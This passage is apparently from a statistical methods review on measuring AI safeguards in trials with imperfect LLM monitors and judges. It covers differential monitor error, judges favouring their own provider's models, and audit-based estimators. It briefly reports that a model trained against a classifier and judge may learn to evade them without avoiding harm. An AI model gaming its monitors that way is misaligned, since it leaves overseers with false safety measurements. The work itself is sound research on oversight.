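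With three possible scores, researchers can estimate these shares by counting. When the reading is richer, such as a judge's answers to fifty questions or an embedding (a long list of numbers that summarizes a text), they train three models on the readings. One predicts the harm label, another the trial arm, and the third whether a case comes from the trial or the auxiliary sample. A simpler version uses only the model that predicts harm, but its estimates are somewhat less precise.

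Richer readings also make the assumptions harder to satisfy. If measurement stability holds for whole transcripts, it holds for any score calculated from them, but it can hold for a score without holding for the transcripts. For example, a safeguard may add a standard warning that appears in the transcript or its embedding but doesn't affect the score from a monitor that ignores such warnings.

### Cross-fitting and standard errors

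A model trained on the trial's own readings will pick up chance differences between the arms. If researchers used the same cases to choose the function and to estimate the effect, some of those chance differences could end up in the result. Cross-fitting avoids this problem. In a safety trial, it works as follows:

1. Split the trial sample and the auxiliary sample at random into two halves. If users contribute several conversations, keep each user's conversations together.
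2. Learn the function from the first half of each sample.
3. Apply it to the second half of each sample and calculate the ratio.
4. Swap the halves, repeat the calculation and average the two estimates.

Rambachan and colleagues compute the standard error by bootstrapping the estimation half while keeping the function fixed. In their applications, they resample whole villages or sub-districts.

The confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even if all three models are wrong, provided that the learned function converges as the samples grow and has different averages in harmful and harmless cases. A poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This is useful for AI monitors because nobody can write down a correct statistical model of how a language-model judge responds to text. The intervals can still be invalid if measurement stability fails or there is a direct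 effect.

If researchers fix the function in advance, they can use the formula

SE² = [*V*₁/*n*₁ + *V*₀/*n*₀ + τ² × (*W*₁/*m*₁ + *W*₀/*m*₀)] / (*a*₁ − *a*₀)²,

where *V*₁ and *V*₀ are the variances of *H* in the two arms, and *W*₁ and *W*₀ its variances among the labelled harmful and harmless cases. For flags, this is the formula for shared error rates given earlier. With 10,000 conversations per arm, 100 labelled harmful cases and 1,000 labelled harmless ones, switching from flags to the most precise weights reduces the standard error from 0.37 to 0.27 points. The 95% interval narrows from between −1.73 and −0.27 to between −1.54 and −0.46.

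### Checking that the reading is informative

The ratio is unreliable if the gap is close to zero, as the Rogan-Gladen correction is when sensitivity barely exceeds the false positive rate. Economists face the same problem with instrumental variables, a method that also estimates an effect by dividing one difference by another. Rambachan and colleagues recommend using the tests for weak instruments to check whether the gap is clearly different from zero.

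The size of the gap means little by itself, because multiplying the function by ten multiplies the gap by ten. Researchers should compare the gap with its standard error. In the running example, the gap for flags is 0.77 with a standard error of 0.04, or 19 standard errors from zero. In the crop-burning trial, the gap was 0.262 with a standard error of 0.048, or about 5.5 standard errors. The check uses only the auxiliary sample, so a monitor can pass it easily and still work poorly in the trial.

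### Comparing different functions

If the assumptions hold, every function with a nonzero gap should give the same estimate of the effect, apart from chance. Researchers can test this with the *J* statistic, which measures how far the estimates differ relative to their random error. A large value is evidence against the assumptions, but researchers cannot tell from it whether measurement stability failed or the intervention had a direct effect.

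The test needs a reading with at least three possible values. Any function of a yes/no flag only rescales and shifts it, which leaves the ratio unchanged. A company that stores only flags therefore cannot run the test and also loses the extra precision.

The next table shows how the estimates would respond to four problems in the running example, where the true effect is −1 point.

| Problem | Estimate from flags | Estimate from high scores only |
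|---|---|---|
| Harm in the trial is subtler: 30% of harmful cases score high, 40% medium and 30% low | −0.87 | −0.60 |
| A fifth of the trial's harmful cases get the same scores as harmless ones | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| The safeguard makes 1% of harmless conversations score like harmful ones | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Reviewers of the auxiliary sample miss 10% of harmful cases and mislabel 1% of harmless ones | −1.11 | −1.11 |

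The test can detect only the problem in the first row, because the two estimates differ only in that row. Even for that problem, a test with 10,000 conversations per arm would reject the assumptions about one time in eight. An 80% chance of rejecting them would require about 124,000 conversations per arm.

In the other rows, some cases get scores typical of the opposite kind, or reviewers put some cases in the wrong group. These problems change every function's estimate by the same amount, so the test can't detect them however large the trial is. The third row is the most worrying for safety trials because the safeguard halves harm, but every function gives an effect close to zero. The agreement between the estimates could make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

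The test also cannot detect a failure of random assignment. If riskier users ended up in the control arm, every function would correctly measure the resulting difference in harm, but the safeguard would not have caused all of it. Because the tests leave these gaps, Rambachan and colleagues also provide a sensitivity analysis that allows limited violations of the assumptions.

### Two applications in India

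The best real test of the method so far uses a trial in which the outcomes are known. A randomized trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric payment cards, called Smartcards, earlier in some sub-districts than in others. Administrative records measure poverty throughout the study area. Rambachan and colleagues hid the outcomes for 155 sub-districts and kept those for 136 others, none of which had received the cards early. They also used labelled villages from outside the study. The reading for each village was a set of 4,050 numbers derived from satellite images and night-time lights.

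For three measures of poverty, the estimates had the same sign as the benchmark that used every outcome, were similar in size, and did not differ significantly from it. The confidence intervals were about as wide as the benchmark's for one measure and 31% wider for another. These results are encouraging, but the effects were hard to distinguish from zero, so even a moderately biased method might have passed these comparisons.

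The table shows the estimated effects for the Smartcards and crop-burning trials in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The simple function is the predicted probability of the outcome. The full function combines all three predictions.

| Outcome | Simple function | Full function | *p*-value of the *J* test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village in the lowest quarter for consumption | −4.9 (7.3) | −5.3 (4.4) | 0.87 |
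| Village with only low-income households | −2.4 (3.4) | −2.6 (2.2) | 0.81 |
| Village with only low- and middle-income households | −4.3 (5.4) | −4.5 (3.6) | 0.92 |
| Field not burned | +19.3 (9.9) | +14.2 (7.8) | 0.19 |

Adding the predictions of arm and sample reduced the standard errors by 21% to 40%. The *J* test did not reject the assumptions for any outcome. Rambachan and colleagues had the Smartcards outcomes, so they could also check directly whether treated and untreated villages with the same outcome had similar readings. For consumption, this check marginally rejected the assumption of no direct effect, although the *J* test for the same outcome gave a *p*-value of 0.87. A safety trial without harm labels could run only the *J* test.

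The crop-burning trial has no benchmark. Imputation gave an effect of 7.5 points with a standard error of 3.8. The ratio gave an estimate nearly twice as large, with double the standard error. Both estimates are a little under two standard errors from zero.

The labels came from surveyors' spot checks, which could detect burning only in the days just before each visit. If some fields that surveyors recorded as unburned had burned at another time, the measured gap would be too small and the estimated effect too large. Comparing functions may not reveal this error, as the last row of the table of problems shows. A safety trial would have the same problem if reviewers recorded only the harm that users reported within a week.

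### Simulations with and without trial labels

Researchers know the true effect in a simulation, so they can measure bias exactly. Rambachan and colleagues based their simulations on data on forest cover in Uganda and on the Smartcards villages. Imputation's 95% intervals contained the true effect as rarely as 25% of the time in the forest simulations, and never in some of the Smartcards simulations. The ratio's intervals contained the true effect close to 95% of the time.

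In *Causal Inference with Satellite Imagery*, Alsharif, Rambachan and colleagues (2026) ran the simulated conservation trials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Brazil and Indonesia mentioned in the previous section. Each trial had 1,000 plots, and the auxiliary sample had another 1,000. The researchers randomly assigned the plots to the arms, gave each plot a forested or unforested status, and drew its reading from real readings of plots with that status. They then hid the status of all the trial plots in one version and all but 250 in another.

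The table gives the results for the Democratic Republic of the Congo when the programme raised the share of forested plots by 15 percentage points. Bias is measured in standard errors, and coverage is the share of 500 simulations in which the 95% interval contained the true effect.

| Labelled trial plots | Method | Bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Compare raw scores | −0.70 | 89.6% |
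| None | Impute from auxiliary labels | −0.77 | 86.8% |
| None | Ratio | −0.04 | 94.4% |
| 250 | Prediction-powered inference, trial labels only | −0.02 | 94.2% |
| 250 | Prediction-powered inference, trial and auxiliary labels | +1.18 | 77.0% |
| 250 | Ratio, trial and auxiliary labels | 0.00 | 96.0% |

Raw scores and imputation were nearly unbiased when the programme had no effect, but their bias grew with the size of the effect. Doubling the number of auxiliary labels from 1,000 to 2,000 left the bias of imputation at −0.76. Imputation also remained biased when the auxiliary plots had the same share of forest as the control arm.

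Prediction-powered inference was unbiased when it used only the randomly chosen trial labels. Adding the auxiliary labels made it badly biased. Even when the programme had no effect, the method's 95% intervals excluded zero in 22% of simulations instead of the expected 5%. The bias almost disappeared when the auxiliary plots had as much forest as the trial plots without the programme, and changed direction when they had more.

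Rambachan and colleagues explain why auxiliary labels can bias prediction-powered inference. The method assumes that the monitor's average error in each arm is the same in both samples, but that average depends on how common harm is. In the running example, suppose all the labels came from an earlier pilot in which people at higher risk had chosen the safeguard, so harm was 1 point more common with the safeguard than without it. Prediction-powered inference based on flags would estimate 0.77 × (−1) + 0.23 × (+1) = −0.54 points, while the ratio would still give −1.

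The ratio can use both sets of labels, because labelled trial cases contribute to both the numerator and the denominator. In simulations by Alsharif and colleagues with 250 labelled trial plots, the ratio's average standard error was 3.3 points, compared with 3.9 for prediction-powered inference using only the trial labels. Getting the same improvement from a larger sample would take about 40% more data.

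Among trial cases in the same arm with the same harm status, the choice of which to label must not depend on the monitor's reading. This rules out reviewing mainly flagged conversations without reweighting them. The labelled cases don't have to be a random subset, and they can all come from one arm, as in the Smartcards trial.

These simulations concerned a common outcome. They were designed so that measurement stability held and the programme had no direct effect on the readings. They therefore do not show how the ratio performs when an intervention changes the readings directly.

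## When the intervention changes the monitor's errors

Random assignment makes the users and requests in the two arms alike, apart from chance, but the intervention changes the replies. The monitor reads those replies, so it may miss a larger share of the harm in one arm than in the other, or raise more false alarms. This differential error can make a useless safeguard look effective or hide the benefit of a good one.

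### Error rates that depend on the arm

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, define the problem formally. Just as each case has two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) and *Y*(0), it has two potential readings, *R*(1) and *R*(0). Each arm *t* then has its own sensitivity and false positive rate:

*s*ₜ = Pr(*R*(*t*) = 1 | *Y*(*t*) = 1) and *f*ₜ = Pr(*R*(*t*) = 1 | *Y*(*t*) = 0).

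Random assignment makes the potential outcomes and potential readings independent of the arm a case enters, but it does not guarantee that *s*₁ equals *s*₀ or that *f*₁ equals *f*₀.

Guerdan and colleagues illustrate this with data on a programme of extra care for high-risk patients. The algorithm that selected patients used the cost of their medical care as a stand-in for medical need. High cost was a different kind of signal for patients in the programme:

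| | High need recorded as high cost (sensitivity) | Lower need recorded as high cost (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 61% | 37% |
| Enrolled | 87% | 64% |

The likely reason is that enrolled patients were under closer medical supervision, which costs money whether or not they need it. These patients were not randomly assigned, but the same thing would happen in a randomized trial. In a chat assistant, a safeguard that asks users follow-up questions would give the monitor more text in which to find signs of harm.

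Suppose researchers measure the error rates in the control arm and use them to correct the flag rates in both arms. The control arm's estimate is then right, apart from chance. The estimated harm rate in the treated arm is wrong by

[(*f*₁ − *f*₀) × (1 − *h*₁) + (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × *h*₁] / (*s*₀ − *f*₀),

which is equivalent to a formula that Fiedler derives for comparing two models. In the running example, a one-point rise in the treated arm's false positive rate shifts the estimate by about 1.3 points, as noted earlier, but a one-point rise in sensitivity adds only 0.013 points. When harm is rare, sensitivity therefore has to change a great deal to distort the result.

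### Three versions of the running example

The next table keeps the control arm of the running example and changes the safeguard in three ways. The counts are per 10,000 conversations.

| | Control | Harm becomes subtler | Half the harm becomes refusals | Monitor blocks what it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 200 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Harmful and flagged | 160 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Harmless but flagged | 294 | 294 | 334 | 0 |
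| Flag rate | 4.54% | 3.74% | 4.14% | 0% |
| Harm after shared correction | 2.00% | 0.96% | 1.48% | −3.90% |
| Estimated effect (points) | | −1.04 | −0.52 | −5.90 |
| True effect (points) | | 0 | −1.00 | −1.60 |

In the first version, the safeguard prevents no harm. It makes the assistant more polite and less explicit, so the monitor catches only 40% of harmful replies instead of 80%. The flag rate falls to 3.74%, close to the 3.77% produced by the original safeguard, which halves harm. An evaluator who sees only the flags cannot tell the two safeguards apart. With 10,000 conversations in each arm, a significance test on the raw flags would show a benefit about four times in five.

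In the second version, the safeguard turns half of the replies that would have been harmful into refusals. But those conversations still contain the user's dangerous request, and the monitor flags 40% of them. These 40 extra false alarms reduce the measured benefit by almost half, even though they raise the overall false positive rate only from 3% to 3.37%. If the monitor flagged refusals as often as harmful replies, the safeguard would appear to do nothing.

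In the third version, the safeguard is the monitor itself. It replaces every reply that it flags with a standard message, and the company then runs the same monitor on the replies that users received. The monitor flags nothing this time, because the safeguard has already replaced every reply that it would flag. It again misses the 40 harmful replies that it missed the first time, which users still received.

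### Refusals and the end of refusals

There is evidence that monitors flag refusals. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, including some in which the agent carries out a harmful request. For many of these harmful transcripts, they also made versions in which the agent refuses. They set each monitor to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. When prompted to judge the agent's actions, most of the language models they tried as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A single model wrote nearly all the text, so the exact rates may not hold for real conversations.

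Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on what the harm label records. If it records that a user asked for something dangerous, the flag is correct, but then a safeguard that only changes the reply cannot reduce the labelled harm.

The error is in the opposite direction when an intervention removes refusals. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to recognize when an answer should acknowledge real differences between demographic groups. Training reduced the main model's refusals on HateCheck, a test set for hate-speech detection, from 31.5% of prompts to none, and a hate-speech detector's scores rose by 61.9%.

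On prompts that the model had answered both before and after training, the rise was only 4.6%, and scores from a separate toxicity classifier fell by half. Human reviewers examined the few outputs that still failed and classed over 83% as harmless. Most of these argued against hate speech or mentioned a group neutrally. The detector apparently reacted to the subject of the text, which the model's earlier refusals had kept out of its replies.

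Restricting the comparison to prompts that the old model answered also excludes any harmful answers the new model gave to prompts the old one refused, so the small rise of 4.6% is not conclusive without the human review. The restriction is possible only because both versions received the same stored prompts. In a trial with live conversations, each request gets a reply from only one version. Dropping the refusals would remove different sets of requests from the two arms, so the arms would no longer be comparable.

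### A safety gain that depends on the judge

The clearest evidence from a safety intervention comes from *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*. Four language models each answered 300 medical questions twice, once with a standard prompt and once with an evidence-sufficiency wrapper. The wrapper was an instruction to list the available and missing evidence, and to avoid a definitive diagnosis or treatment if the evidence was insufficient. The outcome was "unsafe overconfidence", defined as giving a definitive answer without enough information, and without stating the uncertainty or asking for what was missing.

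According to the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, the wrapper reduced unsafe overconfidence from 49.3% of answers to 24.7%, a fall of 24.7 points before rounding. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers by the same rubric and found a fall of 13.1 points. The two judges disagreed on about a third of the 3,534 answers they both scored. GPT-5.4-nano was stricter in 1,147 of these disagreements and Sonnet in 15.

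Physicians then rated some of the answers without knowing the prompt or the judges' verdicts. They could rate 46 of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe, and two physicians agreed with Sonnet on all 46. The study excluded a third physician's ratings of these answers because the ratings looked automatically generated. In a separate set of 66 answers, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six that most physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the rest.

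These error rates cannot apply to both arms. A judge that flags 45% of safe answers, and unsafe ones even more often, must flag at least 45% of any group of answers. GPT-5.4-nano flagged only 24.7% of answers in the arm with the wrapper. Correcting that arm with these error rates would put its rate of unsafe answers at −37%.

Part of the explanation may be that the 66 answers came disproportionately from risky situations, where the judge might raise more false alarms. But the physicians considered only 9% of even those answers unsafe. If the true rate under the standard prompt was anywhere near that low, the wrapper could not have removed 24.7 percentage points of unsafe answers, and most of the measured fall must have come from fewer false alarms. The wrapper made the models hedge, and a strict judge is less likely to flag a hedged answer, even when the unhedged version would have been safe.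 This conclusion is only rough because the set contained just six unsafe answers.

The study ruled out one cause of differential error. The wrapper makes models print section headings such as "evidence missing", which a judge might reward regardless of the content. To check for this, the study included two other prompts with the same headings but different instructions.

| Prompt | Answers judged unsafe |
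|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% |
| Headings only | 37.7% |
| Headings and an instruction to hold back if evidence is insufficient (the wrapper) | 22.9% |
| Headings and an instruction to commit to an answer | 79.8% |

The rates ranged from 23% to 80% with the same headings, so the judge cannot simply be rewarding the headings. The models did behave differently. But it is still unclear how much of the change physicians would consider a gain in safety, because the same judge scored all four prompts and could flag safe answers more often with some prompts than others.

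The gap between the judges also varied by model. GPT-5.4-nano's flag rate was 54 percentage points higher than Sonnet's on Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers, but only 5 points higher on Grok 4.3's. If the intervention had been a switch from Grok to Gemini, the choice of judge would have changed the estimated effect by about 49 points. In another test, where each case contained a finding that contradicted the others, the wrapper seemed to make Gemini less safe when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge and safer when Sonnet was.

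The outcome also missed a harm, because it counted an answer as safe if the model held back on a question it could have answered. On cases with complete information, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop was 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 58 for Gemini. These figures come from a single automated judge that nobody had checked against physicians.

### Judges and models from the same company

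A company that tests its own models may also use one of them as the judge. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) examined whether this affects the result. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge the missing information. The same four models then judged all 200 replies.

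Suppose the intervention in a trial were to replace Grok 4.3 with GPT-5.5. The estimated effect on the share of overconfident replies would depend on the judge:

| Judge | Grok 4.3's replies | GPT-5.5's replies | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 14% | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22% | 22% | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 26% | 33% | +7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26% | 36% | +10 |

On average, the three judges from other companies labeled 30% of GPT-5.5's replies overconfident, while GPT-5.5 labeled 14% of its own that way. Each percentage is based on about 50 replies, so a difference of this size could be partly due to chance.

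Some of this gap is general leniency, since GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge across all the models' replies. General leniency is a minor problem in a trial because it affects both arms, but a preference for one arm's replies biases the comparison between them. Afrasyab separated leniency from preference by subtracting each judge's leniency towards the other models, which reduced GPT-5.5's apparent preference for its own replies from 16 points to 11.

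In a regression on all the verdicts, judges tended to favour models from their own provider (*p* = 0.04). The *p*-value comes from comparing the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings. The real pairing gave the strongest association, so 0.04 is the smallest value the test could have produced. For GPT-5.5 alone, the preference was not statistically significant. Each company contributed only one model, so a judge might prefer a familiar style. The analysis was not part of the original plan.

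There is some evidence that judges don't always favour models from their own company. In Fiedler's study, Google's Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions. It accepted 75% of the correct reasoning by Gemma 3, an earlier Google model, and 98% of that by Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A judge from a third company, Mistral, showed almost the same difference, so the cause was probably something in Gemma 3's text. When a company compares two of its own models, the judge may favour both equally, but the company has to check this.

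Researchers also can't assume that a judge errs in a particular direction. All four judges in Afrasyab's study were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. That clinician approved 52% of a sample of 50 replies, while the judges approved 66% to 84%. In the prompting study, however, the main judge was much stricter than the physicians.

### Damaged text

In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, the study of altered internal activations mentioned earlier, one person checked outputs that a judge had flagged. All 30 incoherent outputs were degenerate text rather than harmful content. Of 30 coherent outputs from a weaker intervention of the same type, 25 were harmful.

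Requiring outputs to be coherent did not always solve the problem. In one small model, the first judge rated 47.7% of outputs unsafe and coherent after one type of intervention and 42.3% after another. A second judge, which assessed whether the output fulfilled the harmful request, put the rates at 0.8% and 36.3%. The first intervention therefore looks slightly worse than the other under the first judge but almost harmless under the second. On a larger model with prompts from the same source, the two judges largely agreed.

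### One monitor as safeguard and measure

When the same monitor blocks replies and measures the result, the estimate depends on whether the company measures before or after blocking. If it measures afterward, the monitor flags none of the replies that users received, and the shared correction gives an effect of −5.9 points. This correction produces a negative harm rate. Setting that rate to zero changes the estimate to −2 points, which would mean that blocking removed all harm. If the company measures before blocking, both arms have a flag rate of 4.54% and the estimated effect is zero. None of these estimates matches the true effect of −1.6 points.

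The company can get a better estimate by calculating how much harm the blocking misses. The control arm's corrected harm rate is 2%, and the monitor misses a fifth of harmful replies, so 0.2 × 2% = 0.4% of conversations should remain harmful. This calculation needs a trustworthy estimate of the monitor's sensitivity. The next table repeats it for different assumed sensitivities, with the flag rate fixed at 4.54% and the false positive rate at 3%.

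| Assumed sensitivity | Harm without blocking | Harm prevented (points) | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.77% | 1.59 | 0.18% |
| 80% | 2.00% | 1.60 | 0.40% |
| 60% | 2.70% | 1.62 | 1.08% |

The harm prevented hardly changes because it equals the number of correct flags. The remaining harm varies sixfold because it consists entirely of cases the monitor does not detect.

Using a second monitor to measure the result helps only if it makes different errors from the first. Suppose the second monitor also catches 80% of harmful replies overall, but catches 90% of those the first would block and 40% of those the first misses. After blocking, it catches only 40% of the harmful replies that remain. The shared correction would then estimate the remaining harm at 0.19% instead of the true 0.40%, and the company would report a 90% reduction instead of 80%.

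Training can create a milder version of the same problem. Pan and colleagues used a toxicity classifier and a language-model judge, DeepSeek-Chat, to find explanations that had become more harmful during training. DeepSeek-Chat also wrote safer replacements, and the researchers trained the model on only those that the classifier scored as less toxic. They reported that problem cases fell by 72.6%. But a model trained this way may learn to avoid what the classifier and the judge detect without avoiding other harm. The model's final toxicity and accuracy were almost unchanged when GPT-4 replaced DeepSeek-Chat as the judge, which is some evidence against this. However, a classifier still measured toxicity, and a separate hate-speech detector gave mixed results.

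### Shared and separate error rates

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new model saves a lot of labelling. Fiedler tested what happens when the judge's errors differ between models, using the biology questions described earlier and similar ones in other subjects. The test treated Qwen 2.5 7B as an existing model with labelled answers and Gemma 3 12B as a new model without any. Fiedler then used the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to correct both models' results, much as a company might use labels from the control arm to correct results in the treated arm.

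Fiedler also proposed a diagnostic in which researchers estimate *s* − *f* separately for each model and calculate the difference, Δ*J*. If its confidence interval excludes zero, researchers should not use the same error rates for both models. The table shows Gemma's results minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subject and judge | True difference (points) | Raw difference | After shared correction | Δ*J* |
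|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.12 (−0.25 to +0.02) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.03 (−0.14 to +0.08) |
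| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 (+5.6 to +12.8) | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −0.10 (−0.25 to +0.04) |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but both judges made it look clearly worse, and the correction more than doubled the error in one case. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction applied the 99% rate to Gemma as well, which put Gemma's accuracy at 24% when the true figure was 77%. The diagnostic gave a clear warning for both judges.

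It gave no such warning in maths or engineering, where the shared correction also produced confident but false differences. In maths, the two models were nearly tied, so even a small bias was enough to make one look better. Fiedler therefore regards an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

Even when Δ*J* is zero, the shared correction can be badly wrong, because sensitivity and the false positive rate may have risen by the same amount. This matters particularly when harm is rare. In engineering, Mistral Large accepted 71% of Gemma's correct reasoning and 36% of its incorrect reasoning, compared with 65% and 20% of Qwen's. The two differences partly cancel in Δ*J*, but both inflate Gemma's estimated accuracy.

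The care programme is an even more extreme case. *s* − *f* is 0.24 for unenrolled patients and 0.23 for enrolled patients, so the diagnostic would detect almost nothing. Yet correcting the enrolled patients' records with the unenrolled patients' error rates would overstate the enrolled patients' need by more than 100 percentage points.

For a rare harm, comparing the false positive rates directly is better, but it takes many labels. In the refusal version of the running example, the rates are 3% and 3.37%. Researchers would need about 35,000 labelled harmless conversations in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

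Estimating error rates separately for each arm would remove the bias. But even with an unlimited number of flags, the company would need about 7,500 labelled harmless conversations per arm to detect the running example's one-point effect. It could detect the same effect by labelling a random 2,300 conversations per arm and comparing the harm rates directly, which is one reason to audit the trial's own cases instead.

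Fiedler's results support the same conclusion. Using separate error rates eliminated confident estimates in the wrong direction, but produced the very wide intervals in biology described earlier. Prediction-powered inference, which used labels from both models, worked best overall. In maths, its estimates were within about a point of the truth. In biology, it got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals excluded the true value.

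### When equal errors are plausible

The assumption of equal errors is most defensible when the intervention changes how often harm occurs but not the text around it. The table below gives a rough starting point for some common interventions.

| Intervention | What changes for the monitor | Are equal errors plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| A daily limit on use | Mainly the number and length of conversations | Often, if their content stays similar |
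| A warning outside the chat window | Only what users write afterwards | Often |
| A stricter prompt for the assistant | Wording, hedging and refusals | Doubtful |
| A new model | The style of every reply | Not without evidence |
| A filter based on the same monitor | The filter removes the cases the monitor can detect | No |

Whether an intervention changes the monitor's errors also depends on what the monitor reads. A change in the agent's tone doesn't affect a monitor that checks a server log for a deleted database, though the intervention could still change where the agent leaves traces. If the monitor reads text, researchers can first remove standard warnings from it, as they would for human reviewers.

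A matched control arm can make some of the monitor's errors equal across arms. In the prompting study, the prompt with headings alone had the same format as the wrapper, so any effect of the headings on the judge was roughly the same in both. A company could give the control arm a neutral notice of the same length as the safeguard's warning. But the trial would then estimate the effect of what the warning says, rather than the effect of adding a warning at all.

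Researchers can partly test whether the monitor's error rates are the same in both arms without labelling anything. Guerdan and colleagues estimate each arm's error rates from "anchors", cases where researchers can reasonably assume they know how likely the true outcome is. In a safety trial, researchers could send the same plainly harmless requests to both versions of the assistant. If the replies were harmless too, every flag would be a false alarm. Testing 35,000 requests would take little work compared with labelling 35,000 conversations.

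The test requests must resemble the text that causes the problem. In the refusal version of the example, plainly harmless requests would show no difference, because the extra false alarms come from dangerous requests that the assistant refuses. The researchers would also have to include dangerous requests and confirm that the assistant refused them.

Even if the monitor's errors differ between arms, knowing the direction of the difference can be enough to put a lower bound on the benefit. Suppose researchers have good reason to think that the safeguard lowers neither the monitor's sensitivity nor its false positive rate. Correcting both arms with the same error rates can then only overstate harm in the treated arm, so the real benefit is at least as large as the estimate, apart from chance. This would apply to a safeguard that turns harmful replies into refusals, unless it also made the remaining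 harmful replies harder to recognize.

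## Auditing a sample of cases in each arm

If a company can apply the reference standard to a random sample of conversations from each arm of the trial, it doesn't have to assume that the monitor errs equally often in both arms, or that error rates from another sample still hold. This is because reviewers find the monitor's mistakes among the same conversations whose harm rate the trial is estimating.

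### Adding the average error to the flag rate

Suppose reviewers audit a random *n* of the *N* conversations in one arm. The company can then estimate the arm's harm rate as

*ĥ* = (average of *R* over all *N*) + (average of *Y* − *R* over the *n* audited).

The first term is the arm's flag rate, *r*. The second term is an average over the audited conversations, counting +1 if the monitor missed harm, −1 if it raised a false alarm and 0 if it was right. A random subset has, on average, the same flag rate and harm rate, *h*, as the whole arm, so on average the second term is *h* − *r* and the sum of the two terms is *h*. This calculation doesn't use the monitor's sensitivity or false positive rate, so both can take any value and can differ between the arms.

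The next table applies the formula to the control arm of the running example and to the safeguard that prevented no harm but made harmful replies subtler. The counts are what reviewers would find on average in 1,000 audited conversations.

| | Control | Treated (harm becomes subtler) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harms | 4 | 12 |
| False alarms | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| Average error (points) | −2.54 | −1.74 |
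| Flag rate | 4.54% | 3.74% |
| Estimated harm | 2.00% | 2.00% |

This safeguard appeared to reduce harm by 1.04 points when the company applied the control arm's error rates to both arms. The audit found three times as many missed harms in the treated arm as in the control arm, and the estimated effect is zero when each arm's own error rates are used.

Statisticians now call this estimator prediction-powered inference. Dell and Rambachan derive it from older work on missing data. Here, the missing data are the harm labels of the unaudited conversations. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasizes that the method remains valid even if the model behind the predictions is wrong. However, the method depends on correct harm labels, and it fails if reviewers pick which conversations to audit for convenience.

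### How much weight to give the monitor

The correction removes bias, but it can make the estimate less precise than ignoring the monitor. In a large arm, the flag rate has little random error, so the precision depends mostly on the average error among the audited conversations. In the control arm, about 33 of every 1,000 audited conversations have an error of +1 or −1, and 29 of those are false alarms. If the company ignored the monitor and counted the harmful conversations in the audited sample, only 20 in 1,000 would contribute to the estimate. The variance per audited conversation is 0.033 with the correction and 0.020 when the monitor is ignored, and dividing by *n* gives the variance of the estimate.

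Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a tuning weight, written *w* here:

*ĥ* = (average of *Y* over the *n* audited) + *w* × (average of *R* over all *N* − average of *R* over the *n* audited).

A weight of 0 ignores the monitor, and a weight of 1 gives the previous formula. The last bracket compares the flag rate in the whole arm with the flag rate in the audited subset. If the subset happens to contain too many flags, it probably also contains too many harmful conversations, so the estimate moves down. The bracket is zero on average, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. If the arm is much larger than the audit, the variance per audited case is

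Var(*Y*) − 2*w* × Cov(*Y*, *R*) + *w*² × Var(*R*),

which is smallest when *w* = Cov(*Y*, *R*) / Var(*R*). For flags, this equals *p* − *q*, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful minus the share of unflagged ones that are. In the control arm, the best weight is 0.352 − 0.004 = 0.35.

The last column of the next table shows how many conversations reviewers must audit in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the one-point effect, if each arm has 10,000 conversations.

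| Estimator | Variance per audited case, control | Variance per audited case, treated | Audits per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only (*w* = 0) | 0.0196 | 0.0099 | 2,300 |
| Full correction (*w* = 1) | 0.0328 | 0.0309 | 3,900 |
| Best weight | 0.0143 | 0.0083 | 1,900 |

The best weight cuts the variance of the labels-only estimate by 27% in the control arm and 16% in the treated arm. These percentages equal the monitor's reliability in each arm, which for flags is the squared correlation between the monitor's readings and the labels.

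The figures assume that the monitor reads every conversation at no extra cost, which is reasonable if it runs anyway. A company that would have to pay for a large language model to read 20,000 conversations should compare that price with the price of the about 800 reviews the readings would save.

The company has to estimate the best weight from the audit. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, in large samples, using the estimated weight never makes the result less precise than using the labels alone. In a small audit, the estimated weight is noisy, and this guarantee does not apply.

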